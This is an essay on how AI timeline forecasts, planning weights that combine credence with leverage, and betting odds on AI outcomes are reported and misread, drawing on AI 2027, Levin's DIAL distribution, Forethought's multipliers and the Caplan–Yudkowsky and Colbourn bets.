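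A reader of Ord's essay on broad timelines objected that AI 2027 was set in its authors' most likely year, which he found slightly dishonest. Their medians were 2028 and 2031, so he thought they should have chosen 2029 or 2030. He expected that if 2027 passed without superhuman AI, the public would decide that such forecasters are always wrong and miss the point of the warning. Another critic observed that, by the authors' own beliefs, events would probably discredit the warning just before people needed it.

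Lifland replied that he did not find a modal year misleading, as long as it falls roughly between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster is open about it. He conceded that he could reasonably have pushed for a year between his own view and Kokotajlo's. He had also given some weight to the argument that people needed to hear that things could change drastically very soon.

Someone else defended the early date with an analogy. A person might expect a project to take six months but list steps that add up to four, because the six months include a buffer for delays she can't name in advance. The step-by-step version is easier to follow and criticise. The objector answered that a plan without delays shows what happens when everything goes well, so 2027 was earlier than the authors expected.

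The two-stage model supports the objector. A storyteller who always picks the most likely next step will have each stage last one year, for a total of two years, but the most likely total is five years. The scenario was in fact written by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Lifland described a related problem to Filan. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story that always picks the most likely event for each month will never include it, although the chance that it happens at least once within two years is about 52%. He thought the scenario probably still had too few surprises.

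The authors, however, judged 2027 to be about the most likely year for superhuman coders to arrive, rather than getting it by adding up the steps, and the two-stage model doesn't count against that judgement. By Lifland's account, the year also met his condition on percentiles. The authors met his condition on openness only in part, since a person who saw only the title or the newspaper quotation would not have learned that 2027 was a mode. Kokotajlo later wrote that, of the three titles he had favoured in a team survey, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like", the one without a year in it, would have been better in hindsight.

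### Old mode, new median

The confusion grew when the authors revised their forecasts. They released the new model on 30 December 2025, and within weeks several newspapers reported that they had pushed back their predictions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the errors they found in this coverage:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.
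- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median parameters. The Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four papers took the date that the model's website showed by default as Kokotajlo's view. It came from Lifland's parameters.

Mixing statistics or settings made the change in forecasts look larger. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of between two and three years. Measured from his old mode of 2027, the delay looks like three to four years. Using Lifland's settings also makes the change look larger. A reader of the December announcement wrote approvingly that the median for the automated coder had moved from 2027 to 2031. A co-author replied that his own had moved more like 2027 to 2029, because he and Lifland preferred different settings.

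The authors had made some of these mistakes easy. Their announcement described a three-to-five-year shift in "our median" for full coding automation, but its detailed comparison used only Lifland's parameters. They also acknowledged that they had not reported the new mode or the old medians very prominently. They did state on the website, in the top left corner, whose parameters the default used. They had also stressed their uncertainty several times in *AI 2027*, so the claim that they were confident about 2027 is harder to excuse.

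The dates below were all in use around the same two times. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and "final" means all-things-considered.

| As of | Date | What the date is | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 | Mode, roughly, of every author | Superhuman coder |
| April 2025 | January 2027 or September 2028 | Model run with Lifland's median parameters | Superhuman coder |
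| April 2025 | 2030 | Lifland's final median | Superhuman coder |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Kokotajlo's final median | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Lifland's final median | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2031 | Model run with Lifland's median parameters | Superhuman coder |
| January 2026 | Mid-2032 | Lifland's final median | Automated coder |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Kokotajlo's final median | AGI |
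| January 2026 | January 2035 | Lifland's final median | AGI |

As of January 2026, Kokotajlo's final median for AGI was a year earlier than the model's date for a superhuman coder, an easier milestone. The dates seem contradictory unless the reader knows that the first is Kokotajlo's and the second comes from the model run with Lifland's settings.

A forecast needs to specify its milestone as well as its statistic. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

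After the coverage, the authors added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027* and switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters. They also published a history of both men's medians for AGI, along with a table that puts modal years, medians and runs with median parameters in separate columns, and all-things-considered forecasts and model outputs in separate rows.

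They had less success getting the articles corrected. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one author reported that they had written to the contact address of every publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article. A commenter advised them to contact the reporters and their editors directly.

### Forecasts that hold on a condition

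A forecaster may also give a date that applies only if something else happens. Suppose a survey asks experts how likely AGI is to arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, by what year they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived. The median answers are 80% and 2050.

A headline that says "experts expect AGI by 2050" suggests a 50% chance by that year. Without the condition, the chance is lower:

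P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

For a single person with these views, the calculation would be exact. Her unconditional median would be the year when her conditional probability reached 62.5%, which would be later than 2050. Someone who gave AGI a 45% chance of arriving before 2100 would have no unconditional median this century, but her conditional median could still be 2050.

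For a panel, 40% is an approximation. The 80% and the 2050 are each the middle answer to a separate question, and they may come from different people. Suppose the panel had three members:

| | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Tom | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Wei | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

The medians of the first two columns multiply to 40%, but the median of the members' own answers is 27%. The two figures would match if the members came in the same order on both questions, so that the person most confident of AGI this century also expected it soonest, and so on. Real panels may come close to this, since people who expect AGI soon tend to be surer that it will come at all. The survey's organisers could avoid the problem by asking each member for the probability of AGI by 2050 and taking the median.

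A forecast's condition can also go unstated. In their update for the second quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Brendan Halstead admitted that they had not been clear about whether they were forecasting what would happen or what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays. In practice they had hardly thought about such delays, and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided to assume the fastest technically feasible pace in all later forecasts, which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

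The condition could matter a good deal. Suppose the forecaster's table at the start of this section assumes the fastest feasible pace, so her 52% for year 8 holds only if nobody slows AI down. If she also gives a 30% chance to a slowdown, and only a 20% chance to AI by year 8 in that case, her unconditional probability is 0.7 × 52% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 42%. Her median moves later, although her view of the technology is the same. Part of any change between the group's earlier forecasts and the 2026 update may therefore come from the new condition.

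The same update contains another conditional date. It estimates that AI had been progressing at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of that speed. Kokotajlo treated this as one piece of evidence among several and moved his own forecast only one month earlier because of it. Reporting "mid-2027" as his new prediction would have repeated the January mistake.

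Scenarios are conditional too, even when they include dates. Lifland told Filan that *AI 2027* has a second, happier ending partly to show what success would look like, although the authors thought the other ending more likely. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were.

Holden Karnofsky named one version of this method in *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022). *Nearcasting* means working out what to do about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's. The assumption gives people something concrete to reason about, and a nearcaster doesn't have to think it is the most likely future. Her conclusions depend on the assumption, so she should say separately how likely she thinks it is. *AI 2027* could have labelled its story in the same way, as a forecast of what would follow if superhuman coders arrived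 in 2027, and given a probability for that arrival alongside it.

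## Giving the planning weight beside the probability

If a forecaster publishes a planning weight alongside the probability and the leverage that connects them, listeners are less likely to mistake the weight for a probability.

### The three-number form

For each scenario, the forecaster gives her credence, her leverage factor and the planning weight that follows from them. In the worked example she would write, "Early arrival is 20% likely, has three times the leverage of middle arrival, and gets 48% of my planning weight." She should also say whose effort and what kind of work the leverage describes, because a funder who shares her credences may have very different leverage.

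A reader who has all three columns can redo the multiplication. If she had published credences of 20/50/30, leverages of 3/1/0.5 and weights of 76/21/3, the reader would soon find that she had applied her leverages twice. Any two of the columns are enough to rebuild the other, apart from rounding. Dividing the weights by the leverages gives back the credences:

pᵢ = (wᵢ / Lᵢ) / Σⱼ (wⱼ / Lⱼ)

Dividing the weights by the credences gives the leverages, up to a constant. A reader who has only the weights can't rule out any set of credences above zero, since some set of leverages would fit it.

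Dividing the weight by the leverage doesn't recover the probability when the leverage is zero. Ladish's card player puts 100% of her planning weight on a 5% chance of drawing a card that saves her. The other draws have zero leverage and zero weight, so a reader can't work out their 95% probability from those two figures, and she has to state it.

Her case also shows that rescaling to 100% removes information she needs to decide whether to concede. The weight on the saving draw would be 100% whether its chance was 5% or 0.5%. If winning is worth $100 to her and conceding now saves time worth $1, she should play on at 5% and concede at 0.5%. Similarly, a forecaster deciding whether to work on AI at all needs the products before rescaling. In the worked example they sum to 1.25 units of good, which she can compare with the good she could do in another field. The 48/40/12 split only helps her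 once she has decided to work on AI.

### Levin's DIAL distribution

*Timelines to what?*, which Trevor Levin wrote for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, contains a published example of this form, with one important change. Levin starts by estimating when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future. He uses figures that Greenblatt endorsed in a conversation, which put 15% of "decision importance" before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. He then multiplies these by leverage and rescales them to get what he calls the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

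| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | DIAL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products sum to 103.3. Working backwards from the rounded weights, a reader gets 14.7, 24, 19 and 39, which rescale to 15/25/20/40.

Levin acknowledges that the leverages are the weakest inputs. He "crudely" repurposed them from median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and thinks they may be totally wrong, though he finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones. Because he published them, a reader who disagrees can substitute her own. Halving the leverage of 3 to 1.5 lowers the weight on the years before 2029 from 44% to 28%, and doubling it to 6 raises the weight to 61%.

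Levin applies the weights to a choice about a master's degree in public policy. The student would study through 2027 and 2028, and the degree would then let her do 40% more good per year until the end of 2036, when its benefit would end. If she plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the two options tie exactly, because five years at 1.4 times the effect do as much good as seven years of ordinary work.

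A simplified version of the calculation shows what the other columns add. Suppose that if she studies, she gives up all the good she could do before 2029. By decision importance, she gives up 15 points and gains 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18, so she should take the degree. By DIAL weights, she gives up 44 points and gains about 17, so she should start work now. Levin reaches the same two conclusions.

The separate columns also show how much the advice depends on the doubtful multiplier of 3. Starting work beats studying whenever 15 × L is more than 18, or when leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times that of the following years. The student can therefore accept the advice even if she thinks Levin's multiplier should be half as large. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect her choice, because the degree makes no difference then.

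### Decision importance is not a credence

Levin's 15% before 2029 is a share of decision importance, not the chance that AI arrives by then. The same post, again following Greenblatt, gives about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Decision importance is therefore concentrated later than arrival, with only 40% of it before 2033, although the chance of automation reaches 50% almost two years earlier.

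A period's decision importance can differ from the probability that AI arrives in it, because important decisions don't all happen when AI arrives. Levin thinks that some have probably happened already, others will come shortly before or after AI becomes dangerous, and if people survive that period, they will still have to decide how to use what AI can do. A period's decision importance is the share of important decisions that would fall in it, averaged over arrival scenarios and weighted by the credence in each.

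The forecaster with credences of 20%, 50% and 30% might expect the decisions to fall like this, if they matter equally in total whenever AI arrives:

| If AI arrives | Credence | Decisions in the early period | Decisions in the middle period | Decisions in the late period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Late | 30% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Decision importance | | 15% | 43% | 42% |

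Her decision importance for the early period is 0.2 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, although she gives AI a 20% chance of arriving then. Someone with different credences and a different view of when the decisions happen could get the same 15/43/42.

Dividing a DIAL weight by its leverage therefore recovers decision importance. A reader who wants the probability that AI arrives in a given period needs a fourth column, and Levin gives only two points of it. For the years before 2029, a reader could take 15%, 25% or 44% from his post, but only the 25% is a probability that something will happen.

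### What "timelines" should mean

Levin goes further and proposes that when people ask "timelines to what?", the default answer should be "when the most important decisions will get made". He calls the DIAL distribution the key timeline.

For someone choosing a career, Levin's distribution is more useful than a date for artificial general intelligence. People often treat such a date as a deadline and dismiss any plan that would produce results after it. Levin's distribution gives some value to work that produces results later, because important decisions will remain. A student using it also doesn't have to argue over which capability counts as arrival, and she has to consider where she can have an effect, which the capability forecast leaves out.

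Most people already use "timelines" to mean beliefs about when AI will arrive. If Levin told a journalist that his timelines were 44% before 2029, the journalist would report a 44% chance of AI by then. Another forecaster might also take the 44% as a probability and multiply it by three again.

Even if everyone learned the new meaning, a researcher and a funder who agreed on every question about AI would no longer report the same timelines, because their leverages differ. No event could show that the 44% was wrong, either. By 2029 everyone will know whether AI research and development was fully automated by September 2028, and can score the forecasters who gave probabilities for it, but nobody will be able to observe how the leverage-adjusted importance was divided. Someone who recorded only her DIAL distribution would have no track record, and a change in that distribution could come from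 a new view of the technology, a new job or drift.

It is simpler to keep Levin's calculation under his name for it, DIAL, and reserve "timelines" for credences about arrival than to make decision importance without leverage the default. That default would remove the differences between researcher and funder, but the figure would still sound like an arrival probability and still be hard to score. A listener who hears "44% of my DIAL distribution" will probably ask what that is, but she would think she already understood "my timelines."

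### Other ways of reporting the factors

Forecasters separated probability from leverage long before DIAL. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI that comes "later", 20 to 70 years out. He wrote the relative value of an extra hour as a product of three ratios:

- how likely soon is compared with later;
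- how well people can tell today what work will help in each case;
- how much work each problem will receive in total before someone needs the answer.

The total matters because he assumed that each doubling of the work adds about the same chance of success. He thought this was a reasonable approximation when nobody knows a problem's difficulty to within several orders of magnitude. The value of an extra hour is then inversely proportional to the work others do. If the later problem will get ten times as much work as the sooner one, an hour on the sooner problem raises the chance of success ten times as much as an hour on the later one.

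Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that the soon scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, had a 1.5-fold advantage in foresight, and would receive a tenth as much work. The product of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 is 3.3, so by these estimates an hour of work on the soon scenario was worth about three times as much as an hour on the later one. As percentages, the credences are 18% for soon and 82% for later, the leverage ratio is 15 to 1, and the planning weights are 77% and 23%. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work today attracts more work later, which cut the leverage ratio to 3 and the planning weight on soon to 40%. He expected the truth to lie between the two.

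The researchers disagreed much more about leverage than about probability. Their estimates of the likelihood ratio ran from 0.17 to 1.7, a tenfold range. For the two leverage factors, their estimates ran from 0.5 to 3 for foresight and from 1.4 to 30 for total work. Multiplying the lowest estimates gives a combined leverage ratio of 0.7, and multiplying the highest gives 90. Part of the contrast may come from the method, since the researchers discussed likelihood before estimating it but did not discuss foresight or total work. If they had published only planning weights, readers would have seen a large disagreement and probably attributed it to different forecasts of AI.

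Cotton-Barratt also warned of this misreading. He said that if work on early scenarios grew too large and conveyed confidence that AI was coming soon, it might look silly when the danger didn't arrive on schedule, and people would then pay less attention to the more likely case that AI would come later. He thought forecasters could guard against this.

Five years later, Kokotajlo was rethinking his priorities because his timelines had shortened. In an EA Forum post, kokotajlod (2020), *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, he asked for reasons to lean towards plans for short or long timelines "besides, of course, the probability" of each.

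Forethought's 2026 note, by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, addresses only the question about leverage. It gives multipliers for full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| Automation by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill | Taylor, with 2035 set to 1 | MacAskill, with 2035 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 | 1 | 1 |
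| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Each multiplier estimates how good the future would be if AI came by that date and did not take over. Taylor's 0.21 is the product of four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. She gives a 76% chance that no tiny group seizes control of nearly everything, 97% that the world avoids other catastrophes, 57% that people with good enough values hold power, and 50% that they then work out what they want without going astray and reach good compromises with others. MacAskill's figures are three to five times lower, mainly because he thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to hold power (16% for 2027). Only the ratios between dates matter for planning, so they largely agree about it, and both rank 2035 first.

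These leverage multipliers look like forecasts, even though leaving out likelihood should keep readers from confusing the two. A figure of 0.21 next to the year 2027 could easily be read as a 21% chance of automation by 2027, particularly because it is a probability, though of something else. A label such as "value of the future if AI comes by 2027 and doesn't take over" would prevent the mistake.

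The multipliers also cover only part of leverage, so a person must still estimate how far she could reduce the risk of takeover in each case. Forethought's note advises someone to focus on 2027 rather than 2035 if her reduction in the risk would be 29% greater in 2027, on Taylor's figures, or 54% greater, on MacAskill's. These thresholds assume that she thinks the two dates equally likely. The forecaster gives early arrival 20% and middle arrival 50%, so the required ratio is 2.5 times as large. Her effect on the risk would have to be 3.2 times as great in the early scenario as in the middle one on Taylor's figures, or 3.9 times on MacAskill's.

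If her leverages of 3, 1 and 0.5 describe only how much she could reduce the risk, and her three periods match the note's three dates, then including Taylor's multipliers changes her planning weights from 48/40/12 to 45/48/7. MacAskill's multipliers change them to 39/51/10. Either way, the middle period now has the largest weight, and her credences are still 20/50/30. MacAskill and Taylor warn that likelihood could outweigh their estimated differences in leverage, and that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, might have put 2027 first. They consider the method more important than the figures. Their multipliers apply only to preventing takeover. For work on improving the future in other ways, they tentatively favour dates around 2045.

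Greenblatt's reply to *Broad timelines* gives the probabilities in numbers and the leverage in words, the reverse of Forethought's note. He puts 25% on two and a half years and 50% on five, then lists reasons why most people should focus on short timelines anyway. His reasons are that the problem is more neglected now, people can target their work better at a world that has changed less, the early scenarios are riskier, and concrete near-term problems are easier to think about clearly.

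Readers can't mistake any of this for a higher probability, but they can't check the calculation either. They can still work out how much leverage Greenblatt's advice needs. For the first two and a half years to get half the planning weight, their leverage would have to be three times that of all later years, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. If "short" means five years, those years get more than half the weight at any leverage above 1. His conclusion is much easier to accept on the five-year reading, and if he had given a single rough multiplier, readers would know which reading he needed.

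One reader replied that AI companies such as Anthropic seem to use similar reasoning to justify racing. They say AI could come soon, so they go to the forefront to make it safe, which pushes the forefront forward. Someone else answered that the companies would build advanced AI whatever their justification. The first reader's complaint still points to a limit of the three-number form. The rule for planning weights treats the credences as fixed, but a leading company that prepares for early arrival by building faster makes early arrival more likely. The company would have to count that effect against the leverage of its plan.

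Delaney's suggestion of acting on 30th-percentile timelines combines credence and leverage in one date. Readers can see that he gives AI only a 30% chance of arriving by then, but they can't see the leverage. They can estimate it by assuming that the date splits the planning weight in half. The years before it would then need 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 times, the average leverage of the years after. Levin's figures tilt the plan further, because half of his DIAL weight falls within roughly the first 22% of decision importance.

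### From weights to effort

The share of time that a planning weight of 44% implies depends on how quickly extra effort loses its value, so it need not be 44%. Levin comes close to treating the weight as a share of time when he writes that the AI safety field may not be far from the "allocation implied" by his numbers.

Suppose eᵢ hours of work on scenario i produce wᵢ × f(eᵢ) units of expected good, where f describes the returns to effort and is the same for every scenario. In the best split, the last hour spent on each scenario does the same amount of good, since otherwise moving an hour from one scenario to another would help.

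- With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, and the last hour is worth wᵢ / eᵢ. Setting these equal makes effort proportional to the weights.
- With square-root returns, four times the effort does twice the good, and the last hour is worth wᵢ / √eᵢ, apart from a constant. Effort is then proportional to the squares of the weights.
- With linear returns, every hour on a scenario is worth wᵢ however many came before, so all the effort goes to the scenario with the highest weight.

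For Levin's distribution, the results are:

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL weight | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Effort, logarithmic returns | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Effort, square-root returns | 63% | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Effort, linear returns | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cotton-Barratt assumes logarithmic returns for problems of unknown difficulty, so his argument gives Levin's reading some support for a field as a whole. An individual adds so little to the field's total that her own returns are close to linear, so the best use of her time may be to work on a single scenario. A field that puts 44% of its effort into the years before 2029 and a researcher who puts all of hers there could be using the same weights.

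The leverages in the table must also compare equal amounts of effort in each scenario. People often judge leverage by how much good one more hour would do now, given how much work others are doing, as when they argue that early scenarios are neglected. Suppose a field spends 60% of its effort on early scenarios and 40% on later ones, and another hour would do equal good in expectation in both. Planning weights based on that hour would be 50/50, but with logarithmic returns the 60/40 split is already right, and moving to 50/50 would make things worse. Leverages of this type show which way to shift effort from the current split, and a forecaster who publishes them should say so.

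People can postpone much of the work that helps only if AI arrives late, but they have to do the work for early arrival now. Someone could therefore spend this year entirely on early scenarios and still divide her time more evenly over a career. Delaney notes that some work for late arrival can't be postponed, such as building a community, which takes many years and can't be rushed at the end.

Finally, people spend their hours on projects, and a project aimed at one scenario can be useful in others. Greenblatt expects work on short timelines to transfer well to longer ones, and work on long timelines to transfer less well in practice. A commenter on Delaney's post suggested a table with projects as rows, periods as columns and a rough leverage in each cell, even if only high, medium or low. With made-up numbers and the forecaster's credences, it could look like this:

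| Project | Early (20%) | Middle (50%) | Late (30%) | Expected good per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans using today's techniques | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Training new researchers | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Building a safety field in China | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

The safety plans rank first only because they are also of some use if AI comes later. If they helped only in the early scenario, they would be worth 0.60 and training new researchers would rank first. A single leverage figure for each scenario would have hidden this, so a forecaster whose projects help in more than one scenario should publish the table instead.

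Planning weights can also favour the late scenario. A first-year university student might be 80% sure that AI will transform the world before a long education could be useful. She can leave her courses to learn machine learning quickly, which she expects to do 5 units of good if AI comes early and 2 if it comes later. Or she can stay, build deeper skills and help train others, which she expects to do no good if AI comes early and 50 units if it comes later. Leaving has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 units, and staying has an expected value of 0.2 × 50 = 10. She should stay unless she is more than about 91% sure of early AI.

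The answer depends heavily on the 50, which is a guess. If staying would do less than 22 units of good in the later scenario, she should leave. On her own figures, though, she thinks early arrival is 80% likely, gives it a planning weight of about 29%, and devotes none of her effort to it. Friends who saw her choosing next year's courses would conclude that she expects AI to take a long time.

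## Labelling betting odds

People who disagree about AI sometimes bet on it, and readers tend to take the odds as the bettors' beliefs. Remmelt and Marcus, two EA Forum users, bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000 if there is no crash, and Marcus pays Remmelt $25,000 if there is one. They published the odds with "an implied probability of 16.67%".

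That is the probability at which the bet breaks even. If the chance of a crash is p, Remmelt's expected win is p × $25,000 and his expected loss is (1 − p) × $5,000, which are equal when p is 5,000 / 30,000. Remmelt gives himself roughly a quarter chance of winning and Marcus gives him about 4%, so neither bettor holds the break-even credence. By their own estimates, Remmelt gains $2,500 on average and Marcus gains $3,800.

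Any implied probability between 4% and 25% would have suited both. With Remmelt's stake fixed at $5,000, Marcus could have staked anything from $15,000 to $120,000. If both were betting only for profit, a reader could infer from the odds that Remmelt's credence was above 16.67% and Marcus's was below it, but not by how much.

Marcus, an experienced trader, said he was looking for a profit, but Remmelt was hedging. If the market crashes, Remmelt intends to give his winnings to someone who would organise communities to resist the weakened AI companies. If he thinks a dollar would do twice as much good after a crash as without one, he should take the bet at any credence above about 9%. His acceptance therefore doesn't show that he thinks a crash is more than 16.67% likely.

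The label also needs to describe the event. In this bet, a crash means that at least two of these happen: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Remmelt thinks a crash by 2029 is likely, but expects it to hit mainly investment and thinks subscription revenues could hold up. His 25% is therefore not his probability of an AI crash in the ordinary sense.

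A label for his side of the bet could read: "Accepted $5,000 against $25,000 on two of three revenue criteria by the end of 2026. Implied probability 16.7%, my credence about 25%, partly a hedge." The word "accepted" distinguishes these odds from odds that people publish as offers. An offer commits the person who makes it, while accepted odds may be much better than the worst she would have taken.

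### A doomsday bet that works like a loan

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 as part of a bet on whether AI outside human control will end the world by 1 January 2030. If it has not, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings if the world ended.

If a dollar in 2030 is worth as much as a dollar today, Yudkowsky breaks even when the chance of repaying is one half, which means a 50% chance of doom. But most people prefer money now to money in thirteen years. If r is the yearly rate, after inflation, at which a person discounts future money for reasons other than doom, the break-even probability is

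p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

At about 5.5% annual interest, $100 doubles in thirteen years, so the bet has the same terms as an ordinary loan. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Even the 27% overstates the role of doom if the two men can borrow and invest. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. Suppose Yudkowsky could borrow $100 at 3% above inflation. He would owe about $147 in 2030 if the world survived and nothing if it didn't, whereas the bet costs him $200 or nothing. The loan is better for him however likely he thinks doom is. Similarly, if Caplan invested his $100 at 3%, he would get $147 only if the world survived. The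 bet brings him $200 in that case, so he gains from it whatever his credence in doom, as long as Yudkowsky pays.

Yudkowsky might not pay, and one reader thought the most important question was whether both parties or their estates would remember to settle. A 10% chance of nonpayment would cut Caplan's average return, if the world survives, from 5.5% a year to about 4.6%.

Yudkowsky's reason for betting also had little to do with the odds. In 2016 he had lost bets on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and on the US presidential election, while Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky half-jokingly proposed to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet on the world's survival, and the terms required Caplan to mention this motive. In the comments, Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". Reporting that he had put the chance of doom by 2030 at 50%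 would get both the arithmetic and his intention wrong.

### The same odds over a shorter time

Greg Colbourn, who expects AI to cause human extinction soon, has made two similar bets. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a donor who favours animal welfare, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development. In return, if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. In the other bet, Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

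All three bets pay two for one, but the implied probability depends on how long the money is tied up.

| Bet | Time to repayment | Break-even at 3% real interest | Break-even at 5% | Rate at which it is only a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | 13 years | 27% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | 3 years 8 months | 44% | 40% | 21% |
| Caplan–Colbourn | Under 4 years | About 44% | About 40% | At least 19% |

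Caplan considered the second bet a much better deal for him, because he would double his money in under four years. He added that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction over the next decade at one in ten million. He compared the bet with shares, which have returned about 5% a year after inflation, and calculated that he needed to receive 60% of the promised payment on average. He expected to receive 90%. His break-even probability of 40% was therefore the highest chance of not being paid, for any reason, that he could accept. Given his estimate of extinction risk, nearly all of the 10% shortfall he expected came from the ordinary risk of default.

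Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. His median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so he expected to lose slightly on the money alone. He said his main motive was to show that he was serious. He also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that amount in 2028. At that valuation, he would gain from the bet even if he were sure of surviving to repay it. His credence in doom still affected the decision, because the donation seemed urgent to him only if extinction was near.

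Several people told Colbourn he could borrow for much less than 21% a year. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, that loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10% and carried their own risks, and that a loan would attract less attention. One critic thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a disagreement about facts if it loses money on average and the publicity makes up the loss. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose, saying he hoped his investments would more than double if the world survived. Knowing the odds wouldn't help a reader settle that argument, which is about Colbourn's investments and his reasons for betting.

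### Probability times the value of money

The same difficulty affects every bet, including small ones on ordinary events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI arrives early. Let p be a person's credence in early arrival, a the value to her of an extra dollar if it happens, and b the value of an extra dollar if it doesn't. She will buy a small number of contracts at any price up to

q = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

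Suppose a bettor has credence p in an event, and a dollar is worth a to her if the event happens and b if it doesn't. Her choices depend only on the products pa and (1 − p)b, much as planning weights depend on the product of credence and leverage. Someone watching her bets can work out her implied probability q, but q equals p only if a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases. If money is worthless to her once the event happens, a is zero, and she will pay nothing for a contract that pays out on the event, however likely she thinks it is.

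Suppose two people both give early arrival a 20% chance, and assume that the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely proportional to her wealth. Nadia owns shares in an AI company and would have $1 million if AI came early and $200,000 otherwise. A dollar is worth a fifth as much to her in the early case, so she will pay at most about 5 cents for the contract. Omar would lose his job if AI came early and have $50,000 instead of $200,000. A dollar is worth four times as much to him in the early case, so he will pay up to 50 cents. The most they will pay differs by about a factor of ten, although their credences are the same.

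Betting smaller amounts doesn't help. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that when payoffs are small, curvature in a person's utility for money can be ignored for practical purposes. But Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the expert's fortune, apart from the bet, must also be independent of the event. Nadia and Omar don't meet that condition, so their prices would be 5 and 50 cents even for a single contract.

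A year later Kadane and Winkler compared three ways of eliciting an expert's probability. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) reprinted the analysis. In the lottery method, the expert chooses between a prize that depends on the event and the same prize with a known chance. Scoring rules pay according to the accuracy of a stated probability, and promissory notes have a value that depends on the event. If the expert values money linearly, all three yield her true credence. If she doesn't, but has no other stake in the event, the lottery method still works, and the other two work only in the limit as payoffs shrink towards zero. If she doesn't value money linearly and does have another stake, all three can fail.

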